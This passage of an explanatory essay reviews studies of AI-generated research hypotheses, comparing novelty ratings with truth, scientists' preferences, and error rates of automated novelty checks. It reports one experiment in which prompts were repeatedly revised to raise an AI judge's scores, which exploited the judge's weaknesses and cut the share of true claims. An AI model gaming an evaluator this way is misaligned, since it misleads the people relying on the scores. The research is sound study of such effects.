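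The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring whether a claim is true. Before the experiments, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some said their scores assumed it would. Afterwards they could see the results. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, because the methods hadn't changed. Reviewers' judgments of novelty therefore seem to depend partly on how much they know about an idea's weaknesses.

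Ding and colleagues describe the study as showing that ideas rated highly novel did not survive execution. This slightly overstates the finding, because the study compares AI ideas with human ones, not more novel ideas with less novel ones. But Si and colleagues found that scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases, which supports the more modest conclusion that early ratings predict results poorly.

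The study doesn't report a false-originality rate, but Si and colleagues have released their data. Someone could choose a cut-off for "did not work", take the ideas below it, and count how many the first reviewers had rated as novel. With 24 AI ideas, the estimate would be rough, and it would apply only to an old model and one kind of research.

### Novel, probable and worth pursuing

Bao and colleagues studied many more ideas but tested none of them. They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them for hypotheses. The preprints' authors then rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

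Probability mattered most to the scientists. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, other things being equal. An extra point of novelty went with an increase of only 0.12 points, so a hypothesis would need about 2.6 more points of novelty to make up for one fewer point of probability.

Scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable but less novel. This suggests that they often rate a hypothesis higher on one quality and lower on the other, though the published analysis gives no direct correlation between the two. A model trained to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel was almost useless for predicting which the scientist would call more probable, with an accuracy of 44% to 53% depending on the field.

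These scientists probably wouldn't choose ideas for originality alone, so the filter in the invented example is harsher than their own judgement would be. But the probabilities they gave are opinions, and a scientist may find a hypothesis probable because it fits a mistaken belief. Knowing that an AI system had written the hypotheses may also have affected their answers. The study therefore can't show how often the original-looking hypotheses were false.

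### Claims with a known answer

To find out, researchers need many new-looking claims they can check. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used two published tables of machine-learning results that cover every combination of a limited set of design choices. Models proposed claims such as "this change helps more when that setting is high", and a program checked each one against the tables. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims about the first table were true, and 41 of the 296 about the second.

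In one experiment, a language model repeatedly revised the instructions for proposing claims to raise an AI judge's scores for novelty and quality. The scores rose for all three models that proposed claims and for both tables, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. When Sonnet just listed ten claims about the first table, 79% were true, and a fall of that size would leave 25% to 43%.

This is the closest published evidence to the invented example, because selecting for a judge's approval made the results less true. But the score combined novelty with quality, so novelty may not have been the cause. Repeatedly revising the instructions also exploits a judge's weaknesses more thoroughly than filtering a finished list does, and the result comes from a single run of the revision process.

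Date cut-off tests give similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, the system with the 5.8% hit rate had the lowest average originality score, 4.20 out of 10. The more elaborate version of that system had the highest score, 5.64, but a hit rate of only 1.4%.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had an AI judge rate 200 ideas and compared the ratings with a score based on similar later papers and their citations. Among the 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature first, higher novelty ratings went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation was weaker for the other 100 (−0.14) and could have been due to chance. Jiang attributes the pattern to the judge giving high ratings to grand but vague proposals, such as a "holistic framework", which were too general to match any paper.

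Part of the pattern may come from the method. Ideas score higher when they resemble published papers, so an unusual idea is less likely to score well, whether or not it is true. The model that wrote the ideas was also trained on text up to December 2023, and the papers it was supposed to anticipate date from June 2023 onward, so it may have memorized some of them. Tao and colleagues note that an original idea without a match may also be ahead of its field.

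### What strict checks discard

A check that rejects false claims may also reject true and surprising ones. In the invented example, suppose a second check of the 53 outputs rated original rejects 27 of the 33 false ones and 5 of the 20 correct ones. Of the 21 that remain, 15 (71%) are correct, but the check has removed a quarter of the correct original results. A check that rejected 60% of both kinds would lose 12 correct results and leave the share of false ones unchanged at 62%.

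In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in novelty checks. They rewrote 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals, which a good check should reject. They also generated ideas from papers published in 2025 and kept 400 for which a later paper had made at least one of the idea's contributions and no earlier paper they searched had made any. A good check should accept these.

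Their own check, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into between one and four claims. It finds similar claims in earlier papers and rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. Each rating becomes a number e between 0 and 1, and the check combines these from highest to lowest, with each counting half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

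If the three closest claims had ratings of 5, 3 and 1, the values of e would be 1, 0.5 and 0, and the coverage would be 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71. A stronger language model then reads the matched claims and decides whether the whole proposal is new.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Disguised papers rejected after removing the original from the search | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
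| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| Filter from an earlier study by Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| ARC (matches words) | 22% | 0% | 0% |

The worry is justified for several of these checks. At the extremes, in the last two rows, one filter rejected almost everything and the other almost nothing. But ClaimNov and CoI-Agent caught nearly all the disguised papers and kept nearly all the later-realised ideas, so a strict check doesn't have to discard new work. The difference between the two could be due to chance. ResearchAgent normally gives only a rating, so its figures depend partly on the pass mark that Liu and colleagues chose.

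ClaimNov did better than CoI-Agent on proposals that mixed old and new contributions. When the researchers added one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov passed 91 of them and CoI-Agent passed 76.

The search was easier than a real one because the check compared each disguised paper with at most 20 others. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disguised the papers, generated the ideas and made the final decisions.

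More importantly, these error rates measure only how well the check judges whether a claim is new, not whether it is true. A later paper that takes up an idea may find that it fails. If the system claims that M reduces nerve scarring, ClaimNov should pass the claim because it is new, whether or not it is true. A better novelty check could even raise the false-originality rate by passing new but false claims that a cruder check would have rejected indiscriminately.

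Yang and Shi knew which claims were true, so they could test whether selection discards surprising truths. They scored each claim 1 if true or 0 if false, then subtracted the probability that a panel of other models gave it, corrected for the panel's usual errors. If the corrected probability is 30%, a true claim adds 0.7 to the total and a false one subtracts 0.3. A positive total means the claims were true more often than the corrected probabilities predicted.

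Sonnet drafted 30 claims about the first table and was then told to choose ten, preferring those it believed but expected other models to doubt. This raised the total by 1.77 per run compared with asking for ten claims, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. Telling it to keep the claims most likely to be true gave about the same total as no selection.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. About ten claims that recurred across runs supplied most of the gain, and allowing for this repetition widens the gain's 90% range to between 0.38 and 3.30. Some of the gain came from avoiding claims that were only narrowly false. When Yang and Shi used Sonnet's own expectations instead of the panel's, the gain could have been due to chance. Sonnet also did not seem to follow its instructions exactly. In separate ratings, it gave a probability of 55% or more to fewer of the chosen claims than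 of the rejected ones.

The study by Si and colleagues could also have revealed good ideas that reviewers undervalued, because the researchers carried out ideas regardless of their early scores. The weak relation between early and later scores suggests that filtering by early score would have discarded some of the better projects, though 43 ideas are too few to estimate how many.

A system can also miss surprising truths by never proposing them for checking. Bao and colleagues looked for hypotheses that an expected effect is absent, such as "K has no effect on nerve scarring". Only 0.8% of papers contained one, and every model proposed them less often than that. In 90.6% of the papers that did contain one, none of the models proposed one. A research system with the same tendency would seldom suggest that K has no effect, even if that were true and contrary to what everyone in the field expected.
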